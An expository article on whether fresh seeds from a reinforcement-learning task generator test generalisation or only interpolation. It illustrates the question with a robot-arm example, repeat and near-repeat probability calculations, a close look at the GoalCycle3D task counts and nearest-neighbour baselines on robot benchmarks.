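# Whether fresh draws from the training task distribution test generalisation

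## Random task generators and the dispute over what they test

A random task generator is a program that turns random numbers into problems for a learning system to practise on. Researchers use such programs to make game levels, mazes and goals for simulated robots, partly because a generator practically never runs out of problems. After training, they usually test the system on more problems from the same generator and offer the score as evidence that it can cope with new cases. Some researchers think the score is plainly evidence of this, since the system has never met the test problems before. Others reply that the test problems are just more of what the system trained on, and that a good score may not show much.

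### A robot arm and a square

A robot arm at the edge of a table has to move its fingertip to a goal point inside a one-metre square on the table. The goal's position is given by x, its distance in metres from the square's left edge, and y, its distance from the near edge, each between 0 and 1. The arm receives both numbers as input, so it doesn't have to search for the goal.

One pair (x, y) is one *task*. More generally, a task is a single problem instance, and its *parameter vector* is the list of numbers that fixes it. The arm's vector has two entries; if the friction in the joints and the weight of the hand also varied, it would have four. (Benchmark designers often use "task" more broadly, for a whole kind of job such as reaching or pushing.)

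The *task distribution* is the probability distribution from which the tasks are drawn. For the arm, it is uniform, so any two patches of equal area are equally likely to contain the goal. Its *support*, the set of tasks it can produce, is the whole square. The *generator* is the code that draws the tasks. It takes a *seed*, a number that fixes all of its random choices. If seed 7 gives the goal (0.31, 0.84) today, it will give the same goal tomorrow and on anyone else's copy of the program.

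Suppose a researcher trains the arm on 1,000 goals from 1,000 seeds, then tests it on 100 goals from 100 new seeds. Each of the 100 new goals is a *fresh draw*, meaning a test task sampled independently from the same distribution as the training tasks.

In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) used Reacher, a simulated two-link arm, in which each seed places the goal at random. They trained and tested on separate seeds, with the number of test seeds fixed at 100. Meta-World, a benchmark suite for a simulated robot arm, includes ML-1, which splits training from test in the same way. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) describes ML-1 as having three kinds of task and testing the arm on goals it did not see in training.

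Testing on new goals is necessary because a controller could score perfectly on the 1,000 training goals without learning to reach any others. It could be a table with 1,000 rows, each pairing a training goal with the motor commands that reach it. The controller would execute the stored commands when given a training goal, but for any other goal it would find no matching row and the arm would stay where it is. This is the crudest form of *memorisation*, which is success that depends on stored answers to particular training tasks.

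The usual way to detect it is the *generalisation gap*, the average performance on the training tasks minus the average performance on the test tasks. Write π for the trained controller (its "policy"), J(π, t) for its expected score on task t, t₁ to t_N for the training tasks and t′₁ to t′_M for the test tasks. Then

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(\pi, t_i) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} J(\pi, t'_j)$$

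The lookup table reaches 100% of its training goals and none of the new ones, so its gap is 100 percentage points. An arm that reaches 97% of the training goals and 95% of the new ones has a gap of 2 points. But an arm that moves at random might reach 1% of each set, which gives it a gap of 0. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) warn about this case in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and recommend using the gap to supplement the test score, not replace it.

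### Why reinforcement learning came to need separate test tasks

Most of the argument has taken place in reinforcement learning, where a system (the "agent") learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Separate test sets are standard in supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples, but reinforcement learning developed without them. Kirk and colleagues point out that on the field's best-known benchmarks, the Atari video games and the simulated bodies of the physics engine MuJoCo, researchers scored the agent on the same environment it had trained in.

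A simulator produces unlimited data, so an evaluator can always score an agent on new experience, which makes it hard to overfit the data. But in 2011 Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues argued in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* that a designer who works with one simulator for long enough can tailor the learning algorithm to it. The designer can do this through the learning rate, the starting values or the way the agent represents its situation. Their extreme case is Mountain Car, a small benchmark whose best policy is well known. An algorithm with that policy written into it will beat every algorithm that has to learn.

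Their remedy was to replace the single environment with a distribution over environments and sample a new environment for each trial. In one of their examples, a helicopter must hover in place in wind that differs from trial to trial. The designer can tune as much as they like but can't know what the wind will be in a given trial.

Whiteson and colleagues worried mostly about what designers put into their algorithms. By 2018, researchers also worried about what large neural networks pick up by themselves. Zhang and colleagues observed that a simulator is finite, deterministic code whose only source of noise is the seed. If the seed is fixed, they argued, an agent with enough training will exhaust the noise, and "memorization is inevitable." They concluded that the only way to separate training from testing in a simulator is to separate the seeds.

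*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) described training and testing on the same environments as still customary. It noted that this practice concealed a failure to generalise, since agents that had mastered ten levels of a video game often failed catastrophically on the eleventh. The paper introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which each seed produces one level and the only aim is to run to the right and pick up a coin. Even in this simple game, agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on those they had trained on.

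Researchers usually model such set-ups as a contextual Markov decision process, which treats a collection of tasks as one decision problem. A "context" (a seed, an ID or a parameter vector) selects the task and stays fixed throughout an attempt.

### Same distribution or a different one

Much confusion comes from using "generalisation" for both tests on new seeds from the training generator and tests on tasks from another source. Geisa, Mehta and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning*, call learning in-distribution when the training and test data come from the same distribution, and out-of-distribution when the distributions differ.

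For the arm, *in-distribution generalisation* means performing well on fresh draws from the square, and *out-of-distribution generalisation* means performing well on goals drawn from a different distribution. That distribution might spread its goals over a square two metres on a side that contains the old one, so that three quarters of the goals lie where the arm never practised. It might instead put every goal in the top right corner of the old square. Those goals are all within the support of the training distribution, but the distribution has still changed, and the arm's average score will drop if it performs worse in that corner than elsewhere.

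A wider training distribution helps only up to a point. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), on agents that learn how to adapt to new tasks, argues for broader training distributions but adds that an agent may still meet test tasks outside them. How much that matters depends on what the distribution was for. Whiteson and colleagues say that an agent that does well on the chosen distribution but badly on environments unlikely under it is "fit, not overfit", because the distribution represents what the designer wanted. They qualify this, because often nobody knows the real target exactly. The helicopter's designers, for example, may have limited information about typical winds, in which case an agent can do well on the sampled winds and badly in real ones. Whiteson and colleagues call this uncertainty overfitting, and new seeds from the same wind generator would not reveal it.

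### The two arguments

Both sides accept that the training and test tasks come from the same generator. They disagree about what follows. The first argument, the *argument from novelty*, runs like this:

1. The task parameters are continuous, and the researcher samples the test tasks independently of the training tasks.
2. The probability that a test task exactly matches any of the finitely many training tasks is therefore zero, or on a real computer very close to it.
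3. So the agent has no stored answer to any of the test tasks, and memorisation cannot explain its success on them.
4. Success on tasks that the agent has never met, and that it has not memorised, is what "generalisation" means.
5. Therefore, a high score on fresh draws shows generalisation.

The clearest published version of the first two steps comes from outside reinforcement learning. In *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models*, McDermott, Pollet and colleagues (2026) study models that must make predictions for any task in a domain without further training, such as any question a doctor might ask about a health record. They write that if the tasks vary continuously, every task in the evaluation was "almost surely never seen during training", meaning with probability one. They add that this may fail when the set of tasks is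 finite, since a model could then memorise every possible task.

Cobbe and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a very large finite set. They trained one CoinRun agent on an unrestricted set of levels, of which it saw about two million. With 2³² possible seeds, practically every level was new to the agent, and they describe its score during training as a measure of its ability to "continually generalize". They still consider a fixed training set with a separate test a more useful measure. The third step also appears in practice. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the Cultural General Intelligence Team (2022) trained agents to follow an expert through a simulated landscape and remember the route. They tested the agents on held-out tasks to rule out the possibility that an agent was replaying a fixed route from training instead of learning the route from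 the expert.

The second argument, the *argument from location*, starts from the same generator:

1. The training tasks and the test tasks come from one distribution, so every test task falls in the region from which the training tasks also came.
2. If the training tasks are numerous enough, they fill that region well, and a fresh draw has training tasks close by.
3. An agent can solve such a task by adapting its answers to the neighbouring training tasks. This is interpolation, in the sense of closeness, and it requires no rule that would hold anywhere else.
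4. A score that an agent could reach by interpolation alone does not show that the agent can do anything more.
5. Therefore, a high score on fresh draws may show only interpolation.

Kirk and colleagues come closest to this position. They write that a set-up in which an agent trains on everything the generator can produce, apart from some held-out seeds, does not test for generalisation to new tasks "beyond avoiding memorising". They count it as a test of generalisation only "in a weak sense", but they still want it to become the standard way to evaluate agents in reinforcement learning, because it resembles real use more than the old habit of scoring an agent on its own training environment.

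Each argument has a second step that needs checking for the particular case. The argument about repeats depends on how many distinct tasks the generator can produce. The argument about neighbours is plausible for 1,000 goals in a square, but much less obvious for a task with a hundred parameters.

### Repeating a task and locating it

A test goal might be (0.5003, 0.4998), close to the middle of the square. A defender of the argument from novelty checks the list of 1,000 training goals, doesn't find it, and reports that the goal is new. A defender of the argument from location plots the same list, sees training goals on every side of the test goal, and reports that the arm was tested in a familiar region. Both reports are correct, because a goal can differ from every training goal and still lie among them.

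So each side's standard reply tends not to address the other's argument. The argument from location doesn't depend on the arm having seen the exact goal, so it isn't rebutted by pointing out that the arm never saw it. Replying that the arm saw plenty of nearby goals doesn't rebut the second step of the argument from novelty, because a nearby goal is still a different goal. The two sides also want to exclude different rival explanations, memorisation for one and interpolation for the other, and a test could well exclude memorisation without excluding interpolation.

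The papers often have different purposes too. McDermott and colleagues leave shifts in the distribution of tasks between training and evaluation for future work. They consider the subject important but separate, because a model can take on any task in its domain without being able to handle a change of domain. Kirk and colleagues start from robots and vehicles that are trained in a simulator and will be used in a world that differs from it. Most of the apparent contradiction between the two papers' statements about generalisation comes from this difference in purpose.

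Some real disagreement remains. Suppose the controller with the 1,000-row table now handles a goal that is not in the table by using the row for the nearest goal that is. If the arm only has to get within a few centimetres, this will often work. The controller has no row for the new goal, but every movement it makes is a stored answer to some training task. This casts doubt on the third step of the argument from novelty, which infers "no memorisation" from "no exact match". But an arm that had learned the geometry of its joints could get the same score on the same 100 goals, and could also reach points well outside the square. The argument from location therefore shows that the table could have produced the score, but not that a table, or anything like one, did.

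## How likely an exact repeat is

The arm's goals are drawn uniformly from a square metre. If one training goal is (0.31, 0.84), a test goal has a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing in a box one centimetre on a side around it, and a one in a million chance if the box is one millimetre on a side. A test goal that matches the training goal exactly has to land inside every such box, however small, so the chance of an exact match is smaller than any positive number and must be zero.

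Drawing more goals doesn't help. With 1,000 training goals and 100 test goals there are 100,000 pairs that could match, but the chance that any of them does is at most the sum of 100,000 zeros. The argument works for any distribution that gives every single task probability zero. If X and Y are independent draws from it and f is its density, then

$$P(X = Y) = \int P(Y = x)\, f(x)\, dx = \int 0 \cdot f(x)\, dx = 0$$

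This doesn't make a match impossible. Some goal has to come up on every draw, and each of them had probability zero beforehand.

A parameter drawn from a continuous distribution can still repeat exactly if the generator caps its values. Suppose a program draws the friction in the arm's joints from a bell curve and replaces every value above 1 with exactly 1. If a tenth of the draws end up at 1, two independent draws will both have friction 1 about 1% of the time. The whole task repeats only if all its other parameters repeat too, so a single continuous parameter without such a cutoff is enough to make the probability of an exact repeat zero.

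McDermott and colleagues use the argument to settle a question of terminology. They prefer "any-task inference" to the more common "zero-shot inference" because the older term describes what a model trained on, and they care about what it can do after training. In an appendix, they conclude that the two terms are nearly equivalent when tasks vary continuously.

Their caveat about finite sets of tasks, which a model could memorise whole, applies to much of their paper. One of its five running examples is a model with a fixed list of tasks, and two others receive their tasks as natural-language instructions or as structured queries about health records. Instructions and queries are strings of symbols, and any distribution over such strings gives some of them positive probability. A question that doctors often ask could easily appear in both training and evaluation. The argument fits their example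 of models that train on artificial prediction problems sampled from a mathematical distribution much better.

### Counting matches on a computer

Strictly speaking, the caveat applies to every generator that runs on a computer, because computers store numbers to finite precision. The chance of an exact repeat is therefore above zero, so it is useful to know how large it is.

Write n for the number of training tasks, m for the number of test tasks, and N for the number of different tasks that the generator can produce (in the formula for the generalisation gap, N had another meaning). If all N tasks are equally likely, any given test task matches any given training task with probability 1/N. There are nm such pairs, so

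$$\text{expected number of matches} = \frac{nm}{N}$$

The chance of at least one match is never larger than this number, and is close to it when the number is small.

A common way of generating random numbers gives each of the arm's two goal coordinates one of 2⁵³ values, which makes about 8 × 10³¹ possible goals. For 1,000 training goals and 100 test goals, the expected number of matches is about 10⁻²⁷. But if the program starts every task from its own 32-bit seed, it can produce at most 2³² goals, or about 4.3 billion, however precise the coordinates are. The expected number of matches is then about 0.00002, which is still tiny but about twenty-two orders of magnitude larger.

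For the test score, the more important quantity is n/N, the share of test tasks that repeat a training task. The CoinRun agent saw about two million levels out of 2³² possible seeds, so a test on 1,000 random seeds would include about 0.5 repeats on average. There's a decent chance that at least one level wouldn't be new, but n/N is only about 0.05%, and one repeated level in a thousand would hardly change the average score.

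Repeats become a problem when N is small. Suppose a benchmark has a fixed pool of 10,000 levels, and a researcher picks 1,000 at random for training and, without checking for overlap, another 100 at random for testing. On average, ten of the 100 test levels will be repeats. Using different seeds for training and testing prevents this only if different seeds produce different tasks. If the arm's generator rounded every goal to the nearest of 25 grid points, 100 new seeds would produce only goals the arm had already trained on.

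The formula also assumes that all tasks are equally likely, which makes repeats as rare as they can be for a given number of tasks. In general, the chance that two draws match is the sum of the squared probabilities of the tasks. If one of 100 tasks comes up half the time and the rest are equally likely, two draws match about 25% of the time instead of 1%, roughly as often as if there were only four equally likely tasks.

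### The count for GoalCycle3D

Researchers rarely publish this calculation for their own benchmark. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* includes it for GoalCycle3D, a simulated landscape at DeepMind. In a typical game, an agent has to visit five coloured spheres in a cyclic order it isn't told. It gains a point for each sphere it enters in the right order and loses a point for each wrong one. The reverse order also counts as correct, so a random guess has a 1 in 12 chance of being right. An expert that knows the order walks the route for a while and then disappears, and the agent must continue alone.

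The team tested its agents on hand-picked "probe" tasks, which the training generator made with different seeds. It described the separation from the training tasks as "probabilistic in nature" and supported this with a count for a flat, empty world 32 metres on a side. A sphere in that world is 6 metres across, so the team divided the ground into 25 cells, each 6 metres wide. Five spheres can occupy these cells in 53,130 ways, and choosing five colours out of eight multiplies this by 56, for a total of about 3 million layouts. Training used at most 50 such layouts and the test used 12, so the expected number of matches is 50 × 12 divided by 3 million, which is 0.0002, or 0.011 if colour is irrelevant.

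For worlds with obstacles, the team assumed three upright obstacles and three lying flat, each placed on a grid of 1-metre cells. That gives 9 × 10²² possible tasks, compared with 2,500 training tasks and 12 test tasks.

So an exact repeat is very unlikely on any of these counts, but the figures depend heavily on how "the same task" is defined. The table lists the team's three counts first, then shows how the figures change under a different definition.

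| Two tasks are the same if they share | Possible tasks | Training × test tasks | Expected matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| sphere cells and set of colours | 2,975,280 | 50 × 12 | 0.0002 |
| sphere cells | 53,130 | 50 × 12 | 0.011 |
| sphere cells, colours and obstacle cells (1 m) | 9 × 10²² | 2,500 × 12 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| sphere cells, colours and obstacle cells (6 m) | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 2,500 × 12 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
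| sphere cells and correct order | 637,560 | 50 × 12 | 0.0009 |
| sphere cells, after rotating the world if necessary | 13,302 | 50 × 12 | 0.045 |

*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the work, gives the empty probe worlds a side of 20 metres, where the preprint has 32, but its supplement repeats the old count. By the team's formula, a sphere in a 20-metre world is 4.5 metres across, which leaves room for 16 cells and only 4,368 placements. If training again used 50 of them, the expected number of matches, ignoring colour, would be 0.14. That is far more than 0.0002, but still only about 1% of the test placements.

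### What the count leaves out

A grid makes the number of placements finite, but its boundaries between "same" and "different" are arbitrary. Two 6-metre-wide spheres whose centres are 20 centimetres apart overlap almost entirely, yet they count as different if a grid line runs between their centres. Spheres centred at opposite corners of one cell count as the same, even though they are more than 8 metres apart. The team called its count a worst case, which is reasonable for exact repeats, but finding how close the nearest training task lies requires a separate calculation.

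The obstacle count is especially sensitive to this. An obstacle that lies flat is 16 metres long, yet moving it one metre counts as a new task. Placing the obstacles on the same 6-metre grid as the spheres cuts the number of possible tasks by a factor of about six billion. A match is still extremely unlikely, but most of the 9 × 10²² tasks were slight variations on each other.

Another problem with the obstacle count is that it doesn't affect how likely a sphere layout is to repeat. The 2,500 training tasks combine 50 obstacle layouts with 50 sphere layouts, and adding obstacles only makes a repeat of the whole combination less likely. The expected number of test placements that repeat a training placement of the spheres is still 0.011, so an agent that had memorised sphere placements and could steer around obstacles would be just as likely to encounter one it had memorised.

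Parts of a layout repeat far more often than whole layouts do. If two placements each put five spheres in 25 cells at random, they have at least one cell in common about 71% of the time:

$$1 - \binom{20}{5}\Big/\binom{25}{5} = 1 - \frac{15{,}504}{53{,}130} \approx 0.71$$

Over 50 training placements, each cell holds a sphere about ten times. A random test placement has an 85% chance of sharing three or more of its five cells with at least one of them. A route is a series of walks from one sphere to the next, so an agent that remembers many walks could reuse a lot of them in a layout it has never seen.

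Some tasks have different coordinates but look the same to the agent. It senses its surroundings with rays from its body and measures angles from the direction it is facing. Rotating the whole flat, empty world by 90 degrees, along with the agent's starting position, therefore changes the coordinates but not what the agent senses. Counting such rotations as one task cuts the 53,130 placements to 13,302. The agent also can't see the edge of the world, so it couldn't tell a layout from a shifted copy until it bumped into the barrier. Treating shifted copies as the same task as well raises the expected number of matches to about 0.13.

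The same thing happens when tasks differ only in a parameter that has no effect. GoalCycle3D has one parameter for the height of the bumps in the ground and another for their spacing. When the height is zero, the spacing makes no difference, but two flat worlds with different spacings still have different parameter vectors. This weakens another of the team's arguments, that most training tasks were "different by definition" from the probe tasks because their parameters differed. The parameters did differ, but that doesn't establish that the difference mattered to the agent. McDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming in their framework that two tasks are different only if they call for different predictions.

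One correction makes repeats less likely. The team's count left out the order of the spheres, which the generator picks at random for every attempt. Five spheres have twelve possible pairs of orders, so an agent that recognised a placement from training and replayed its old route would usually be wrong. Including the order lowers the expected number of matches, ignoring colour, to 0.0009.

### What the agents did on other tests

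Bhoopchand and colleagues write that their split between training and test tasks makes it possible to rule out overfitting. They also ran other tests, some of which are more informative than the count.

The best of these uses the fact that every game has two correct directions. The expert demonstrated one of them, chosen at random. An agent replaying a stored route would pick the demonstrated direction about half the time. Over 1,000 trials, the agent went the expert's way in every cycle it completed. When the expert demonstrated a wrong order and then disappeared, the agent kept following that order. Without an expert, it couldn't solve the task. Memorised routes seem unlikely to produce this pattern, even if some of the layouts were repeats.

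In an easier setting, with four spheres in a small empty world, an agent eventually learned to do without the expert. The team reports that it tried spheres until it found a correct order and then stuck to that order. Memorised routes wouldn't have been enough, because remembering where the spheres were placed doesn't reveal the new order.

The team also tested agents on recorded human demonstrations, after training them only with a scripted expert. The score compares the points an agent earns with the expert present throughout, present for the first half only, and absent. An agent that ignores the expert gets about 0, one that follows but forgets gets about 0.75, and one that follows and remembers gets about 1. On empty worlds, the final score was 0.85 with four spheres and lower with five, though neither figure is very precise because there were only 12 test layouts. The preprint describes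 all of these tasks as strictly out-of-distribution, because the demonstrator was human and the training worlds never grew to 32 metres. If the empty test worlds were really 20 metres wide, though, their size was within the training range of 20 to 26 metres. The human demonstrator was still new, but all the demonstrations came from one member of the team.

Another set of tests went about 20% beyond the training ranges. The expert left halfway through each attempt, and the measure was the agent's score over the whole attempt divided by the expert's score over the first half. A result of 1 means the agent followed the expert perfectly and then forgot, and 2 means it also remembered perfectly.

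- In worlds of up to 31 metres, the agent could often still follow and remember, but its score fell steadily as the worlds grew. When the terrain and the obstacles were both well beyond the training range, the score dropped below 1.
- The agent had trained on games with five spheres. It also remembered the route well with four, and with six as long as the route didn't cross itself. With six spheres and many crossings, it could follow the expert but had trouble remembering.
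- The agent had never trained with an expert that made random movements. It could still work out and remember the route with up to 30% noise in the expert's movements, and could follow the expert with 50%.

These results are better evidence of a general skill than any count of possible layouts, because the tests included changes that the random split did not. Bhoopchand and colleagues point out that the agent might be remembering either a path over the ground or the order of the spheres, and that their tests don't distinguish between the two. To find out which, they suggest moving the spheres when the expert leaves while keeping the order the same.

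### What the improbability of a repeat excludes

The counts rule out one explanation, lookup by exact match. A controller that only has answers for its training tasks can use them on an average of n/N of the test tasks. For GoalCycle3D in a 32-metre world, this is 50 out of 53,130, or about 0.1%, even ignoring colour. Counting rotated layouts as repeats raises it to 0.4%. A table of stored routes that can't handle any other task would therefore fail on almost all of the test, and so would the arm's table of 1,000 goals.

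But the argument from novelty has to rule out every use of stored answers, and the arm could use the nearest row in its table when there is no exact match. An agent in GoalCycle3D could likewise take the route for the closest layout it knows, or combine pieces of several old routes. Neither method needs a repeat, so making repeats a thousand or even 10¹⁹ times rarer is no evidence against them.

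## How near the closest training task lies

The row in the arm's table nearest to the test goal (0.5003, 0.4998) might be for (0.49, 0.51), about 1.5 centimetres away. If the fingertip only has to stop within 5 centimetres of the goal, the movement stored in that row will succeed. The test goal is then a *near-repeat*, a test task so close to a training task that the stored solution for one also solves the other.

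### Counting near-repeats

Let the *tolerance* r be the greatest distance at which a stored solution still works. If each stored movement stops exactly on its own goal, r is 0.05 metres for the arm. Let v be the probability that one random training goal lands within r of a test goal. For a uniform distribution over the square, v is the area of the disc of radius r around the test goal. For other distributions, it is the integral of the density over that disc.

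One training goal misses the disc with probability 1 − v. The training goals are independent, so all n of them miss it with probability (1 − v)ⁿ, and therefore

$$P(\text{near-repeat}) = 1 - (1 - v)^n$$

The arm's disc has an area of π × 0.05², or about 0.00785. About 33% of fresh draws are near-repeats after 50 training goals, and over 99.9% are after 1,000. Yet the expected number of exact matches between those 1,000 goals and 100 test goals was about 10⁻²⁷.

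These figures leave out the effect of the square's edges. A goal at a corner has only a quarter of its disc inside the square, which lowers its chance of being a near-repeat after 1,000 training goals to about 86%.

With more parameters, the disc becomes a ball and its volume shrinks very fast. In ten dimensions, a ball of radius 0.05 has a volume of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹³. The table assumes every parameter is uniform between 0 and 1 and again ignores edges.

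| Parameters | Tolerance r | v | Near-repeats after 1,000 training tasks | Training tasks needed for 50% near-repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.00785 | over 99.9% | 88 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.0000785 | 8% | 8,800 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.00052 | 41% | 1,300 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.0000016 | 0.16% | 420,000 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ | practically none | 2.8 trillion |

The argument from location depends on a fresh draw having training tasks close by. That is a safe assumption for 1,000 goals in a square, but when tasks have ten parameters, a fresh draw is very unlikely to have a training task that matches it this closely on all ten.

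The same formula gives the typical distance to the nearest training task. In d dimensions, v equals c·rᵈ, where c is the volume of a ball of radius 1 (π in two dimensions). A test task has an even chance of a neighbour within r when nv is about ln 2, so the median distance is

$$r_{\text{median}} \approx \left(\frac{\ln 2}{c\,n}\right)^{1/d} \propto n^{-1/d}$$

Halving the distance to the closest training task takes four times as many training tasks in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten. With 1,000 training tasks, the median distance is 1.5 centimetres in the square. In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, it is at least 0.44, nearly half the range of each parameter.

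Robot data can come close to this prediction. Wang (2026), in *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory*, measured the spacing between 40 human demonstrations of ALOHA cube transfer, a simulated task in which one robot arm picks up a cube and hands it to another. The demonstrations covered a square 20 centimetres on a side, and the median distance from one grasp to the nearest other was 1.39 centimetres. The formula gives about 1.5 centimetres for points spread uniformly over a square that size.

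### Relying on nearby goals

In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018) used a task with the same proportions as the arm's. A simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", has to walk to any given point in a square 10 units on a side. It succeeds if it gets within 0.5 units, which is equivalent to a tolerance of 0.05 in a unit square.

Their method uses a neural network to propose goals that the ant currently reaches between 10% and 90% of the time, instead of drawing training goals uniformly. This concentrates training on goals that are neither hopeless nor already easy. The aim is to maximise "coverage", the ant's average success over all the goals it could be given.

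Nobody can train an ant on every point of a continuous square, so Florensa and colleagues explicitly assume that a policy trained on enough goals in some area will "learn to interpolate to other goals within that area". In a densely trained area, this is interpolation in the sense that each new goal lies close to a trained one. They also assume that a policy trained on some goals will occasionally reach nearby goals, which helps it start learning those too.

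To keep the ant from forgetting what it has learned, training continues on a list of earlier goals. A new goal is added only if it lies further than the tolerance from every goal already on the list. The square has room for no more than about 500 such goals, and once the list is full, every point in the square lies within the tolerance of a listed goal. Any fresh draw would then be a near-repeat, provided that the ant's walks end on their own goals and not at the edge of the tolerance.

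Coverage measures whether the ant can reach every goal in the square, which is what the method was meant to achieve. But it is a poor measure of whether the ant has learned more than a few hundred walks.

### When nearby tasks share a solution

The coverage formula depends on a stored solution working throughout the disc. *Continuous Episodic Control* (2022) introduces an algorithm that chooses actions by looking up similar past situations, on the principle that similar states "generally require similar actions to obtain high returns".

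The mathematical version is a Lipschitz condition, a limit on how fast a score can change. Write πᵢ for the stored solution to training task tᵢ. The condition is that, for any two tasks t and t′,

$$|J(\pi_i, t) - J(\pi_i, t')| \le L\,\lVert t - t' \rVert$$

where L is a constant. If πᵢ can lose up to δ from its score on its own task and still pass, it must pass on every task within δ/L. That makes δ/L a safe value for the tolerance.

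The arm satisfies this condition if its score is the negative of the final distance between fingertip and goal. A stored movement always ends at the same point, so shifting the goal by one centimetre changes the distance by at most one centimetre, and L is 1. With 1,000 training goals, replaying the movement stored for the nearest training goal therefore leaves the fingertip within 1.5 centimetres of the new goal about half the time.

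The tolerance can differ between stored solutions. *Symplectic Inductive Bias for Data-Driven Target Reachability in Hamiltonian Systems* (2026) describes a controller with a finite library of control signals, each assigned to balls in which it is effective. Where balls overlap, the controller picks the signal by a nearest-neighbour rule, and outside all of them it uses a default.

Smoothness fails when two tasks have similar parameters but need quite different behaviour. In the simplest case, a thin upright partition stands across the middle of the arm's table, and two goals a centimetre apart may lie on opposite sides of it. The stored movement for one would drive the arm into the partition on the way to the other. *Learning to Reach Goals via Diffusion* (2023) gives a similar warning about joining recorded trajectories in a room with walls, where states that are close together may not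 be connected.

A wall causes fewer problems when there are more training tasks. With 1,000 training goals and one fixed wall, only about 1% of test goals have their nearest training goal on the other side, and a lookup that checks for the wall can use the nearest goal on the same side instead. As a more general solution, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning with Measurable Task Representation Learning*, train a network to place tasks close together when their rewards and state transitions are similar, so tasks on either side of a wall can end up far apart. The problem with a fixed wall is therefore mostly that straight-line distance is the wrong measure. If every task has its own layout of walls, the layout adds parameters, and the nearest training task may be far away by any measure.

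Small differences matter more when a task involves contact, because a gripper either closes around an object or misses it. *RT-Trajectory* (2023), which studies a robot policy that follows sketched trajectories, compared the robot's test movements with the most similar movements in its training data. Some looked similar in shape but differed in details such as the height of the gripper, and a pick that is a few centimetres off will fail. Wang also found that failures clustered at first contact. Contact therefore means a smaller r in the formula. If the arm had to reach within 5 millimetres of its goal, only about 8% of fresh draws would be near-repeats of the same 1,000 training goals.

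A logical condition can make closeness useless. For example, the arm might have to press a left-hand button if the third decimal of x is even and a right-hand one if it is odd. The correct answer flips every millimetre, but the nearest training goal is typically 15 millimetres away, so its answer would be right only about half the time. Solving this task on fresh draws would therefore require something other than copying the nearest neighbour.

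### Which parameters count

Suppose the generator also randomises the colour of the table, the brightness of the lights and six other things that don't affect how the arm should move. The parameter vector then has ten entries, and the nearest training task measured over all ten is usually far away. But a lookup that ignores the eight irrelevant entries still finds a training goal within 5 centimetres more than 99.9% of the time. The d in the scaling formula should be the *effective dimension*, the number of independent quantities that affect the solution, which is 2 here.

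Randomising two parameters can also add just one dimension, for example when the right movement depends only on the ratio of the motors' strength to the hand's weight.

A parameter can also matter only partly. Suppose a stored movement works as long as each of the eight extra parameters falls in a window covering half its range. Each extra parameter then halves v, so the researcher needs 256 times as many training tasks for the same share of near-repeats. If all ten parameters had to match to within 0.05, the factor would be about 30 billion.

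One of Florensa and colleagues' experiments illustrates the difference. A point moves in a space of up to about six dimensions, but the reachable goals fill only a strip 10 units long and 2 wide, with a thickness of 0.6 in each remaining dimension. In six dimensions, the tolerance is about 0.52. An agent that ignored the last four coordinates and aimed for the middle of the strip would typically be off by only about 0.35 in those directions combined, so for most goals only two of the six coordinates need much attention.

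The number of parameters that a benchmark randomises is a poor guide to how far its test tasks are from its training tasks. A benchmark that randomises a hundred parameters may still have an effective dimension of 2, while one that randomises only two may produce hardly any near-repeats if the tolerance is very small.

### Replaying the nearest training task

Researchers often don't know the tolerance or effective dimension of their tasks, but they can score a baseline that replays the stored solution of the nearest training task. For the arm, this baseline would have a success rate of about 33% after 50 training goals and nearly 100% after 1,000, the same figures the coverage formula gives.

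Suppose a baseline replays the solution to the nearest training task. If it scores 90% and the trained arm scores 92%, the test requires little beyond replay, regardless of what the arm has learned. If the baseline scores 5%, this kind of replay can't explain the trained arm's 92%.

An exact-match lookup is too weak for this purpose. *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning* (2023) tested one on games. The lookup copied the expert's action whenever the current state appeared in a demonstration. It was perfect in deterministic games, but when chance played a part, it did poorly in states that the demonstration didn't contain.

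Published studies have also used nearest-neighbour baselines, mainly in imitation learning, where a robot learns from recorded demonstrations, so the stored solutions already exist. Several of the results concern LIBERO, a popular simulation benchmark in which a robot arm carries out written instructions. In LIBERO, "task" has the broad sense of a kind of job with many possible object placements.

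Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, stored about 137,000 moments from 1,693 LIBERO demonstrations, together with the movements that followed them. At each step of a test, their program finds the 13 most similar moments, no two from the same demonstration, and executes a weighted average of the movements stored with them. It succeeded in 91.7% of 2,000 attempts without any policy training, while nine trained models scored between 71.9% and 97.7%. The program's score fell to 78.6% when it used only the nearest demonstration, and to 77.4% when it had a tenth of the demonstrations, roughly four for each task.

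Their program can switch to another demonstration partway through, which makes it more flexible than the arm's table. Wang tried the cruder version on LIBERO, choosing the nearest demonstration and replaying it without using the cameras to correct it, and it succeeded in 70% of attempts. Wang also tested a policy that blends stored movements and then corrects the result. It scored 92% on the standard placements, 80% after Wang moved every object by 3 centimetres, and 54% after 6 centimetres. So good use of nearby demonstrations is enough to achieve most of a 95% score on standard LIBERO.

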